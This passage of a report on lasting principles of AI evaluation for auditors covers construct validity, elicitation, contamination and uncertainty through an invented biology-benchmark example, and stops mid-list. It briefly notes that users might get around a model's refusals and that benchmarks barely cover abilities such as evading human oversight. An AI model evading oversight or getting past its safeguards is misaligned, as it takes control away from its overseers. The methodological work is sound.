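# Lasting Principles of AI Evaluation and Their Use in Auditing

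## What an AI evaluation produces and what an auditor needs from it

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system, run to support or refute a stated claim about it. The claim can be that the model writes better code than its rivals, or that it cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Developers publish the results in model reports or system cards. Customers, insurers, investors and governments use these to decide how far to trust a model they did not build.

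An auditor is an independent person who judges a claim and its evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have audited company accounts for generations under rules that change over decades, but the software and question sets for testing AI models change within months. Anyone who wants to audit claims about AI therefore needs to know which parts of AI evaluation, if any, stay the same as these tools change.

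### From a claim to a score

The example evaluation is an invented case, though real developers publish tests much like it. The danger threshold for a model in biology is a score of 70% on a benchmark of 200 items. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, and an item is one question or task. The items in this benchmark form 20 groups of 10 related questions. The model answered 124 items correctly, a score of 62%, so its developer claims that it is below the threshold.

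Getting from the claim to the 62% takes many decisions. The evaluator (whoever designs and runs the test, inside or outside the developer) first has to decide what the claim is about, because nobody can observe "dangerous ability in biology" directly. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark, and to note what their definition leaves out. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote this advice for outside evaluators, who mostly use existing benchmarks rather than write their own.

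Next the evaluator turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the model and collects the answer. The description of the test needs to specify the model's set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's name and version, the interface, the configuration, any extra tools and the budget of text or queries. A model with a web browser may well pass items that the same model fails without one, so a claim about one set-up does not apply to the other.

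The evaluator then scores the answers. A program compares multiple-choice answers with a key, while a human expert or a second language model grades free-text answers, usually against a written marking scheme. The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the grades. If the model attempts each item five times, for example, the evaluator can report the average share of correct attempts, which measures how reliable the model is, or the share of items with at least one correct attempt, which measures what the model can do with several tries.

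Last, the evaluator compares the score with the threshold and uses the result to assess the developer's claim. The Network's advice does not cover this step, the interpretation of results. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents draft guidance with a separate part on analysing and reporting results. This step matters most to an auditor because it connects a score on 200 questions to the developer's claim about danger.

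### What a reader of the score cannot see

An evaluation also produces a record of the prompts, answers, grades, settings and earlier trial runs. Outsiders rarely see much of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a model report should disclose about a chemistry or biology benchmark so that outsiders can judge the test. The list includes the number of items, a sample question, the exact model version and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability. In the example evaluation, the 70% threshold defines those results.

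In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but all three failed to meet the same seven criteria. No report included a sample question, described in full how the evaluator had prompted and equipped the model, or stated concretely what finding would overturn its conclusion.

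One case in the same study shows why such details matter. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about faults in virology laboratory work, with one correct answer to pick from each list. o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the newer model was no better at this work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's scores were correct, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out. But readers could not tell from the 59% scores that the models might perform differently in a harder format.

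A complete report can still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that their checklist covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so someone still has to judge the evaluation separately.

### What an audit adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. A criterion is a statement precise enough for an auditor to judge evidence against it. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of how organisations run themselves, but allows their use for other kinds of audit if the auditors have the right competence.

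The standard that best fits a claim about an AI model is probably *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It allows two kinds of engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures, and the auditor judges whether the result is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter. If the developer in the example evaluation ran the benchmark and then hired an auditor, that would be an attestation engagement, and the auditor might not query the model at all.

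The strength of the auditor's conclusion also varies. An auditor giving "reasonable assurance" states a positive opinion on the result, while one giving "limited assurance" does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A reader who doesn't check which kind "audited" refers to can easily overestimate the strength of the conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to bring in an outsider. Developers may miss the risks of their own systems, since close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. As evidence, the paper cites pre-release tests by the UK and US government AI institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed. These results are good evidence for outside testing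 but weaker evidence for auditing, where the outsider may only examine a test that the developer ran.

Whoever does the audit needs the record of the evaluation, because the 62% result can't be audited on its own. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may normally take on the work only if they expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. For the example evaluation, that evidence would include the 200 items, the model's answers, the grades, the exact model version and settings, and an explanation of why 70% marks the start of danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep nearly all of this, along with labels that separate trial runs from the final run. The labels would help an auditor check whether the 62% came from the only full run or from the most convenient of several.

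"Benchmark" and "evaluation" each have more than one meaning. The IAASB defines criteria as the "benchmarks" used to measure something, so an accountant who hears "benchmark" may think of the 70% threshold, while an AI researcher thinks of the 200 questions. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), still only an outline, uses "evaluation" as the broad term and treats testing as one way of doing it. The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and acknowledges that others call this a benchmark.

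### Three kinds of knowledge

An auditor of the example evaluation would draw on three bodies of knowledge, which age at different speeds.

Audit procedure covers how to stay independent, gather evidence and report. It applies equally to a factory, a charity or an AI model. ISO bases its auditing guidance on seven principles, including integrity, confidentiality and reliance on verifiable evidence. The 2026 edition keeps the same seven principles as the 2018 edition.

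Principles of evaluation method cover whether the test measures what the developer claims, how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's ability, whether the model had already seen the answers, and how uncertain the score is. Some of these questions may be new to an experienced accountant.

Knowledge of tools goes out of date fastest. Inspect and Moonshot, for example, are software packages that send items to a model, log the answers and include many public benchmarks. An auditor may need to read an Inspect log today and another program's log in a few years.

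Both sets of audit rules let auditors use a specialist, but ISAE 3000 does not let them leave everything about the test to one. ISO lets a technical expert advise the audit team without acting as an auditor, and the IAASB treats skill in assurance as distinct from expertise in the subject. Under ISAE 3000, however, the person responsible for the conclusion must know enough about the subject and its measurement to accept that responsibility, and must also judge whether the expert's work is adequate. An auditor who cannot tell a good answer about leaked test questions from a bad one cannot meet either requirement. That person cannot reasonably be expected to know every tool, so the principles of evaluation method are the natural place to look for the minimum they need to know.

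### Principle, procedure and setting

In this report, a principle is a question that every evaluation must answer, whatever tool it uses. A procedure is a method for answering that question. A setting is a particular value, tool or threshold that the evaluator uses in the procedure.

Weighing goods shows the difference between a principle and a setting. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a shop's bags of coffee hold the net weight stated on the label. The scale shows the weight of coffee and bag together, so the inspector has to ask how much of it is coffee. That question is a principle, because no scale, however good, will remove it. The usual procedure is to weigh empty packaging, called the tare, and subtract its weight. How many empty bags to weigh, and on which scale, are settings.

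*NIST Handbook 133* (McGuire, Sefcik and colleagues, 2026) gives US inspectors a full procedural guide to such checks. In the 2023 edition (NIST, 2023), the inspector defines the lot, chooses a sampling plan, picks packages at random, finds the tare and works out each package's error against its label. The inspector then checks both the average error and the largest individual shortfalls. That edition also offers three kinds of tare (used dry, unused dry and wet) and special instructions for vacuum-packed coffee and pressurised cans. One principle can therefore have several correct procedures, depending on the product being weighed.

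| | Weighing coffee | Evaluating an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | How much of this weight is coffee? | How uncertain is the score? |
| Procedure | Weigh empty packaging and subtract it | Compute a margin of error that allows for related questions |
| Setting | Number of empty bags; choice of scale | Five runs per item; choice of software |

Measurement scientists use "procedure" in much the same way. *Procedure of Measurement*, a glossary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, describes a procedure as a text with enough detail for an operator to carry out the measurement. But they use "measurement principle" to mean the physical effect behind an instrument, such as the stretch of a spring.

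An auditor who confuses these levels will wrongly reject some evaluations and wrongly accept others. If the auditor treats "five runs per item" as a principle, they will reject a sound evaluation that handled uncertainty another way. But almost any evaluation will pass if they ask only whether the evaluator "considered uncertainty".

Two questions remain about the principles of evaluation method. Do they still hold when the technology changes? Are they specific enough for an auditor to check a report against, or for an examiner to test a candidate on?

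How long guidance lasts may depend on how detailed it is. In its 2025 outline, NIST declined to standardise particular testing methods, saying the field was developing too fast, and proposed a general framework instead. In August 2026 NIST still listed that framework as a draft outline. However, caution about methods does not prove that the principles behind them are stable. They may only seem stable because nobody has yet stated them precisely enough for them to be shown wrong.

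There is already some experience with the second question. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that the large accounting firms handled questions about process well, such as whether a platform had documented its systems. It says they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because suitable criteria barely existed and each firm had to devise its own. Brown writes for BABL AI, an audit firm that lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, and so has an interest in arguing that the audit framework is sound and lacks only technical criteria. The account of the missing criteria is still plausible, and it suggests a test for any principle that might supply them. ISO's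 guidelines aim for auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, so two auditors who separately examine the same file on the example evaluation should agree on whether the 62% supports the developer's claim.

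## What recent guidance documents agree on

Two auditors are more likely to agree about the 62% score if they check it against the same written principles. Between May 2025 and August 2026, two government bodies, a research institute, a company and a university team published six documents that might supply those principles. The documents overlap a good deal, but many of the people who wrote them read, cite and work with one another, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the field has found its principles than independent agreement would be.

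### Six documents and their readers

None of the six documents has legal force. They differ mainly in their audience and in whether they cover running an evaluation or describing one.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) and invited comments until the end of March. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside tester. The draft covers automated benchmarks, where software grades the answers. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own best-practice document to complement NIST's text, which it still cited as an initial draft. No final version of NIST's text seems to have appeared since.

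RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is the oldest of the six. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, a category in the EU's AI Act. RAND, a non-profit research institute, wrote the document for developers who must evaluate their models under that law, and for outside evaluators, policymakers and academics. The suggestions cover benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

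NIST's second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), has the widest scope. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessment of almost any AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools). NIST took comments until 6 October 2026. The resulting assessment depends on what each organisation wants to know, so the framework is hard to compare with a list of fixed requirements.

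The other two documents help people describe or question an evaluation. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025) offer a form with 27 questions, some of them optional. They tried it on three well-known benchmarks for image recognition, coding and conversation. A factsheet describes a benchmark, so in the example evaluation it would cover the 200 items and the marking method but not the run that produced the 62%.

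*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) is written for natural language processing researchers. It reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, sorts the criticisms of evaluation into 22 concerns and turns each concern into a checklist question. Dhar and colleagues describe the checklist as an aid to reflection and have not validated it for scoring evaluations.

### Where the documents overlap

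The table compares four of the documents on four principles. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability being tested. Elicitation is prompting, tuning and equipping a model so that its performance reflects that ability. Contamination is a model's exposure to the test items or answers, in training or during the test, that changes its score.

| | Construct validity | Elicitation | Contamination | Uncertainty |
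|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Choose benchmarks that fit the objective | Covered, as "performance optimisation" | Covered | Confidence intervals |
| International Network | Define the ability and justify the benchmark | Record each change to prompts and settings | Consider the risk; keep items private | Standard errors or intervals |
| Bordes and colleagues | Explain how the creators validated the test | Prompts and settings only | Disclose checks and known risks | Intervals and repeated runs |
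| Dhar and colleagues | Give evidence that the task measures the ability | Nothing | Explain how exposure was checked | Justify statistical tests and sample size |

The entry on elicitation for NIST's draft comes from the Network, which notes the difference in vocabulary. ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site, reported the draft's advice on contamination and confidence intervals. RAND, which states its aims more broadly, wants results that are correct for the test conditions (internal validity), that carry over to real use (external validity) and that other people can reproduce.

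Elicitation has the weakest support in the table. An auditor could ask the developer in the example evaluation all 22 of Dhar and colleagues' questions and still not learn whether a better prompt would have raised the model's score from 62% to above 70%. Bordes and colleagues want the benchmark's creators to describe how to prompt the model, but a description of the standard prompt doesn't show how hard anyone tried to improve on it.

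Other candidate principles also recur, most widely reproducibility and validated scoring, which means checking that the grader grades correctly. The Network tells evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Bordes and colleagues ask how often different graders agree, and Dhar and colleagues ask about errors in the answer key and biases in automated graders.

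There is less support for keeping full logs. The Network wants evaluators to keep every input and output, while Dhar and colleagues ask only which procedures, code, data and settings are available to someone repeating the work.

Preregistration means fixing the plan and the analysis before collecting any data. In the example evaluation, a preregistered plan would show that the developer had chosen the 70% threshold before seeing the 62% result. The Network calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but never mentions it in the instructions.

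### How one review combined 730 recommendations

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to consolidate advice of this kind in *Evaluation Cards*. They collected 748 sources by searching two databases in June 2025 and adding results from an AI search tool, suggestions from experts, and the papers' own references. They discarded sources that were irrelevant, too narrow or too old, and extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and distinctions from the remaining 52.

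Two reviewers then separately labelled each item with its type, its purpose and the stage of an evaluation it concerned, and a third settled their disagreements. The team also compared seven existing frameworks and drew 11 categories from them. After comments from experts, it merged these into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later upkeep and reporting. The resulting checklist includes all four principles in the table, as well as validated scoring, logs, preregistration and reproducibility.

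Reuel and colleagues judged that RAND's suggestions, one of the seven frameworks, clearly covered nine of the 11 categories, including defining the ability and reporting results. The suggestions only partly covered the evaluation's purpose and upkeep.

The 52 sources agree most about openness. About 44% of the items concern reporting and transparency, and 78% include transparency or accountability among their aims. Reuel and colleagues infer that most writers blame failed evaluations more on too little disclosure than on how the tests are run. That may be right, but advising someone to report a setting is also easier than saying what the setting should be.

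Only seven of the 730 items fell under prompting and elicitation, the smallest theme. This count probably understates interest in the topic, because the reviewers gave each item only one theme. One of the 52 sources is an elicitation protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the reviewers must have filed much of its advice under other themes.

Reuel and colleagues recorded conflicts between recommendations without trying to resolve them. They found two lasting tensions, which agreement that validity matters does not settle. First, standard tests make models easier to compare, but a test designed for a particular use may be more informative about that use. Second, more thorough evaluations cost more and are harder to carry out.

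### How far reporting falls short

The same team built a database of published results to see how much evaluators report. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the only two such settings were the maximum output length and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. The developer in the example evaluation would leave the same kind of gap if it published the 62% without the temperature setting.

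In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of this gap may come from missing entries in the database, since a developer could have given the temperature in a long PDF report without anyone copying it into the database.

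A similar doubt applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Reuel and colleagues drew much of this information from automatically generated summaries, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so the low median partly reflects missing summaries. Still, no benchmark in the database had a link to a preregistered plan, although preregistration appears twice on the team's checklist.

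Missing settings would matter less if different evaluators usually got the same score. Reuel and colleagues could rarely check this, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

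### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between experts is most persuasive when they reach their views independently. Suppose each group of experts has a 1 in 5 chance of endorsing a useless principle. If four groups work independently, the chance that all four endorse it is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If three of them copy the first, the chance is still 1 in 5.

The two documents are only partly independent. The Network's document builds on NIST's draft, follows similar steps and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. NIST is also a US agency, and the United States is a member of the Network. The two texts should therefore count as little more than one opinion.

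The documents share other authors as well. Ruchira Dhar, who led the review of 257 papers, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*. Three of the four people who wrote RAND's suggestions worked with Anka Reuel on *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper about comparing models with people. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability as goals for evaluations. RAND's suggestions included the first three about six months later, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now requires them.

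*Evaluation Cards* isn't independent evidence either, since RAND's suggestions were among the 52 sources it reviewed. The paper, the Network and the Meta team all cite a 2025 checklist on construct validity by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Some of this overlap is good scholarship, since people who write guidance should read earlier guidance, but a mistake in a popular source can then spread to everyone who relies on it.

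Older research provides somewhat more independent support, though more for some principles than for others. In Dhar and colleagues' review, the earliest paper cited on unreliable statistical tests is from 1998, the earliest on construct validity is from 2016, and the earliest on contamination is from 2023. Elicitation is not among the review's 22 concerns, perhaps because many earlier systems did only one task and needed little prompting.

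The attention a problem receives is a poor guide to its importance. None of the 80 papers that Dhar and colleagues reviewed from 2022 to 2024 focused on the reliability of statistical tests, although a badly chosen test is as misleading now as it was in 1998. Construct validity appears in every row of the table above but is missing from the checklists that ACL and NeurIPS, two major research conferences, give to authors submitting papers. Agreement alone therefore cannot establish a principle, because it varies with the sources consulted.

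Cases where neglecting a principle changed the result would be better evidence. In one small example, o3 and o1 scored the same on a virology test in one answer format but differently in another. Auditors would have good reason to trust a principle supported by many such cases, even if only one document mentioned it.

### What the shared guidance leaves out

The Network's advice covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out the design of new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out human uplift studies, for which it refers readers to RAND. If the developer in the example evaluation wants to claim that its model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, an uplift study would address that claim more directly than the 200 questions would.

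The Network's advice also leaves out how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it and carefully document a score of 62%, but still have no guidance on whether that score supports the developer's claim. Among these documents, only NIST's unfinished draft covers interpretation, in its section on analysis and reporting.

Guidance on testing agents is another large gap. The Network thinks many of its practices apply to agents, but refers readers to other texts for added difficulties such as choosing tools and providing a safe environment for the agent to run in. Reuel and colleagues also left agent testing out of their review, because guidance on it had only begun to appear. Their database suggests that agent testing needs guidance most. No agent benchmark result had a record of the evaluation plan or the limits placed on the agent, and agent benchmarks had the highest share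 of results that came only from the developer.

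## Construct validity: whether a test measures what is claimed

Under all four guidance documents compared earlier, evaluators should show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability they care about. A construct is psychologists' term for something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning. In the example evaluation, the construct is the model's ability to help with dangerous laboratory work, and the evidence so far is a score of 62% on 200 questions.

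### How psychologists came to the idea

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research a publisher should do before releasing a test. Some tests were easy to check. An employer who picks workers with a block-moving test only needs to know whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. Personality tests were harder to check because psychologists had no agreed outcome to compare the scores with.

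In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to defend a test in the harder cases. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A critic can accept this correlation but dispute the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at failing. The researcher then works out what else should be true under each explanation and checks. If the scores also match friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

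On this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. A model's score on 200 questions might support the claim that it knows undergraduate biology but not the claim that it cannot help with dangerous work.

Validity also comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test whose scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that takes creativity, at least 0.60², or 36%, is relevant. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. The lower figure is tentative, because the puzzle may also involve things other than creativity.

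Finally, people who define a term differently cannot rely on the same validation of a test. Someone who takes "aggressiveness" to mean physical assault will reject evidence that satisfies someone who includes hidden hostility. A developer and an insurer could disagree in the same way about a test of "help with dangerous laboratory work" if the developer means knowing the facts and the insurer means fixing an experiment that has gone wrong.

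### Three kinds of evidence

Psychologists have since revised their testing standards, but most evidence for validity still falls under three headings. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies these headings to AI agents.

Construct validity depends partly on coverage, which is whether the test items sample the whole construct or only the part that is easy to test. An evaluator checks coverage by listing what the construct includes and matching the items to the list.

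Another kind of evidence is the relation between the score and an outside outcome. For the biology benchmark, a researcher could give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, let them use models with different scores, and see whether the higher-scoring models help more. The outcome can also be a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings matched how hot things felt, and later trusted the readings more than the feeling.

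The last kind of evidence comes from comparing tests. A test's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models that do well on the biology benchmark do equally well on history quizzes, the benchmark may measure general test-taking ability. It could still be useful, but the developer could no longer describe the 62% as a measure of ability in biology specifically.

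### Two ways a score can mislead

A test can cover too little of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation. Suppose experts sort the 20 groups of questions in the example evaluation and find that 14 concern textbook facts and 6 concern planning and troubleshooting experiments. The model answered 80 of the 140 textbook questions correctly (57%) and 44 of the 60 practical ones (73%), which together make the reported 124 out of 200. But if practical skill is what makes a model dangerous, the benchmark wrongly gives most of its weight to textbook facts, and the model's score on the relevant questions is above 70%.

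Factors unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can also affect the score. Specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance. Cronbach and Meehl mention students who fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

In the example evaluation, refusals are the most obvious possible problem. Suppose the model declined to answer 24 of the 76 questions it got wrong. It then correctly answered 124 of the 176 questions it attempted, or 70.5%, which is above the threshold. This is only a rough estimate of what the model knows, because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest. Whether refusals are a problem also depends on the claim. They weaken a claim about what the model knows, because a user might find a way around them. If the developer claims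 only that the model gives little help with its safeguards on, refusals are part of what the test should measure.

### How 445 benchmarks handle validity

The checklist that several of the guidance documents cite comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a large review of published benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini to discard papers that did not mainly present a new benchmark or that needed media other than text and images. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

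For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon (the team's word for the construct), the task, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first expert confirmed the categories.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but about half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Most of the constructs (61.2%) combined several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. Some 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. About 39% chose at least some items because they were easy to get, including 12.3% that chose all of them that way.

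Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact match with an answer key. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Around a third compared the results with similar benchmarks (35.2%), and similar shares compared them with human performance (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%).

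The reviewers judged that nearly all papers kept their claims within the scope of their definitions. The common weakness was therefore more in the definitions and the evidence linking them to the test items than in open exaggeration.

The review covers only papers at major conferences, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, a notable gap for anyone interested in dangerous abilities. The automatic screening probably lost some relevant papers as well. In a check on 50 papers, it discarded one of the nine that a human would have kept.

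Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations. The table applies each to the example evaluation.

| Recommendation | What it would mean for the biology benchmark |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State which laboratory tasks count as dangerous and which ones the test leaves out |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether the answer format or refusals drive the score |
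| Build a representative set of items | Sample questions from a list of those tasks, not from whichever exam is to hand |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the older tests that supplied questions and compare results on them |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions private and check whether models have seen the others |
| Compare models with statistics | Justify the choice of 200 items and report the uncertainty |
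| Analyse the errors | Read the 76 wrong answers to find out why the model failed |
| Justify the validity | Explain why these questions and this scoring support a claim about danger |

Bean and colleagues tried the list on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They concluded that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, although models have probably seen some of the problems. They were more doubtful that its scores measure general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. They don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every point on the list, but they ask benchmark creators to explain the points they skipped. An auditor could then examine those explanations.

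### An attempt to measure validity

Cronbach and Meehl hoped that statistics could sometimes put bounds on validity. Kearns (2026) tries to do this for language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Kearns is also the second author of the review of 445 benchmarks.

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models from a public leaderboard that tested them under the same conditions. The scores cover 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including tracking shuffled objects, spotting sarcasm and following logical arguments. Scores on two puzzle sets that both involve looking up facts in a list had a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between sports knowledge and a puzzle about liars was only 0.11.

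A standard tool for such data is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores. In its simplest form,

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's 19 scores, f is its level on each hidden ability, L records how strongly each puzzle set depends on each ability, and e is error particular to each set. If two mathematics tests depend strongly on the same hidden ability and a history test does not, the analysis supports both convergent and discriminant validity.

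This basic method found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the puzzle sets. It rose with model size, measured by the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that this supposed ability was actually size. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities influence the scores. It also rescales the scores, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. This version found three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

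Kearns attributes the change to including size, but rescaling the scores seems to be what broke up the dominant ability. When Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the three main abilities accounted for almost the same shares as when size was included (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but it made the other measures slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a puzzle set excluded from the analysis. The new model had a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47) and a lower error on 12 of the 19 sets. However, the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set.

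The thesis shows that researchers can examine convergent and discriminant validity with public data, but doesn't yet provide a validity figure an auditor could rely on. The number and size of the "abilities" depended on how Kearns scaled the scores. None of the puzzles concern safety, and Kearns had no outside outcome to compare the abilities with. The method also needs scores from many models on many tests, so the developer in the example evaluation could not apply it to one model's 62%.

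### What 194,955 questions cover

Caban reports that an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions found that 61.6% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Abilities central to losing control of AI, such as evading human oversight, had no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus".

The original figures come from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025). The team took 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and had a language model label every question with the ones that question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

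The percentages in the two papers match, but Caban describes the corpus too broadly. Prandi and colleagues studied six benchmarks rather than all public benchmarks, and they excluded tests of coding and mathematics. Excluding coding tests made them more likely to find no questions on automated AI research, one of the three capabilities for which they found none.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The 61.6% is an average of the shares from six benchmarks, so a benchmark with 790 questions counts as much as one with 115,700. If every question counts equally, about 54% are labelled as hallucination, 29% as discriminatory bias and 19% as unreliability, with some questions under more than one label. Caban's summary leaves out bias, which ranks second by this count.

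Even the total of 194,955 questions is doubtful. The largest benchmark in the study, MMLU, is a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 of them, but *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, gives 15,908. The dataset's catalogue entry, TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, lists an extra 99,842 questions for training models. Subtracting these from 115,700 leaves 15,858, very close to the original number. About half of the study's questions therefore appear to be training material that evaluators would not normally use as a test.

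Some of the labels also look wrong. The labelling model classified about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Prandi and colleagues admit that most of the "hallucination" questions are ordinary factual ones, where the labelling counts any wrong answer as a hallucination.

The main finding probably holds despite these problems. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and small labelling errors would not raise that number to thousands. A developer could not defend a claim about biological danger with these six benchmarks. Suitable tests may still exist, since Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic report using tests from SecureBio, which the study did not include. There is also some evidence on the capabilities and tendencies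 relevant to loss of control, though *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes it as scattered and unevenly evaluated.

### From 62% to "cannot help"

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers usually take rigour to mean applying methods correctly. They want equal attention to whether the concepts are clear and whether the conclusions follow. In the example evaluation, the argument from the score to the claim that the model cannot help with dangerous laboratory work needs five links.

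1. "Dangerous laboratory work" has a definite meaning. The developer needs a written list of tasks, reviewed by biosecurity experts, and a description of the user, since a novice and a trained biologist need different help.
2. The 200 questions cover what those tasks require. Several experts should separately match each question to a task, and the developer should report the score for each task and any tasks with few or no questions.
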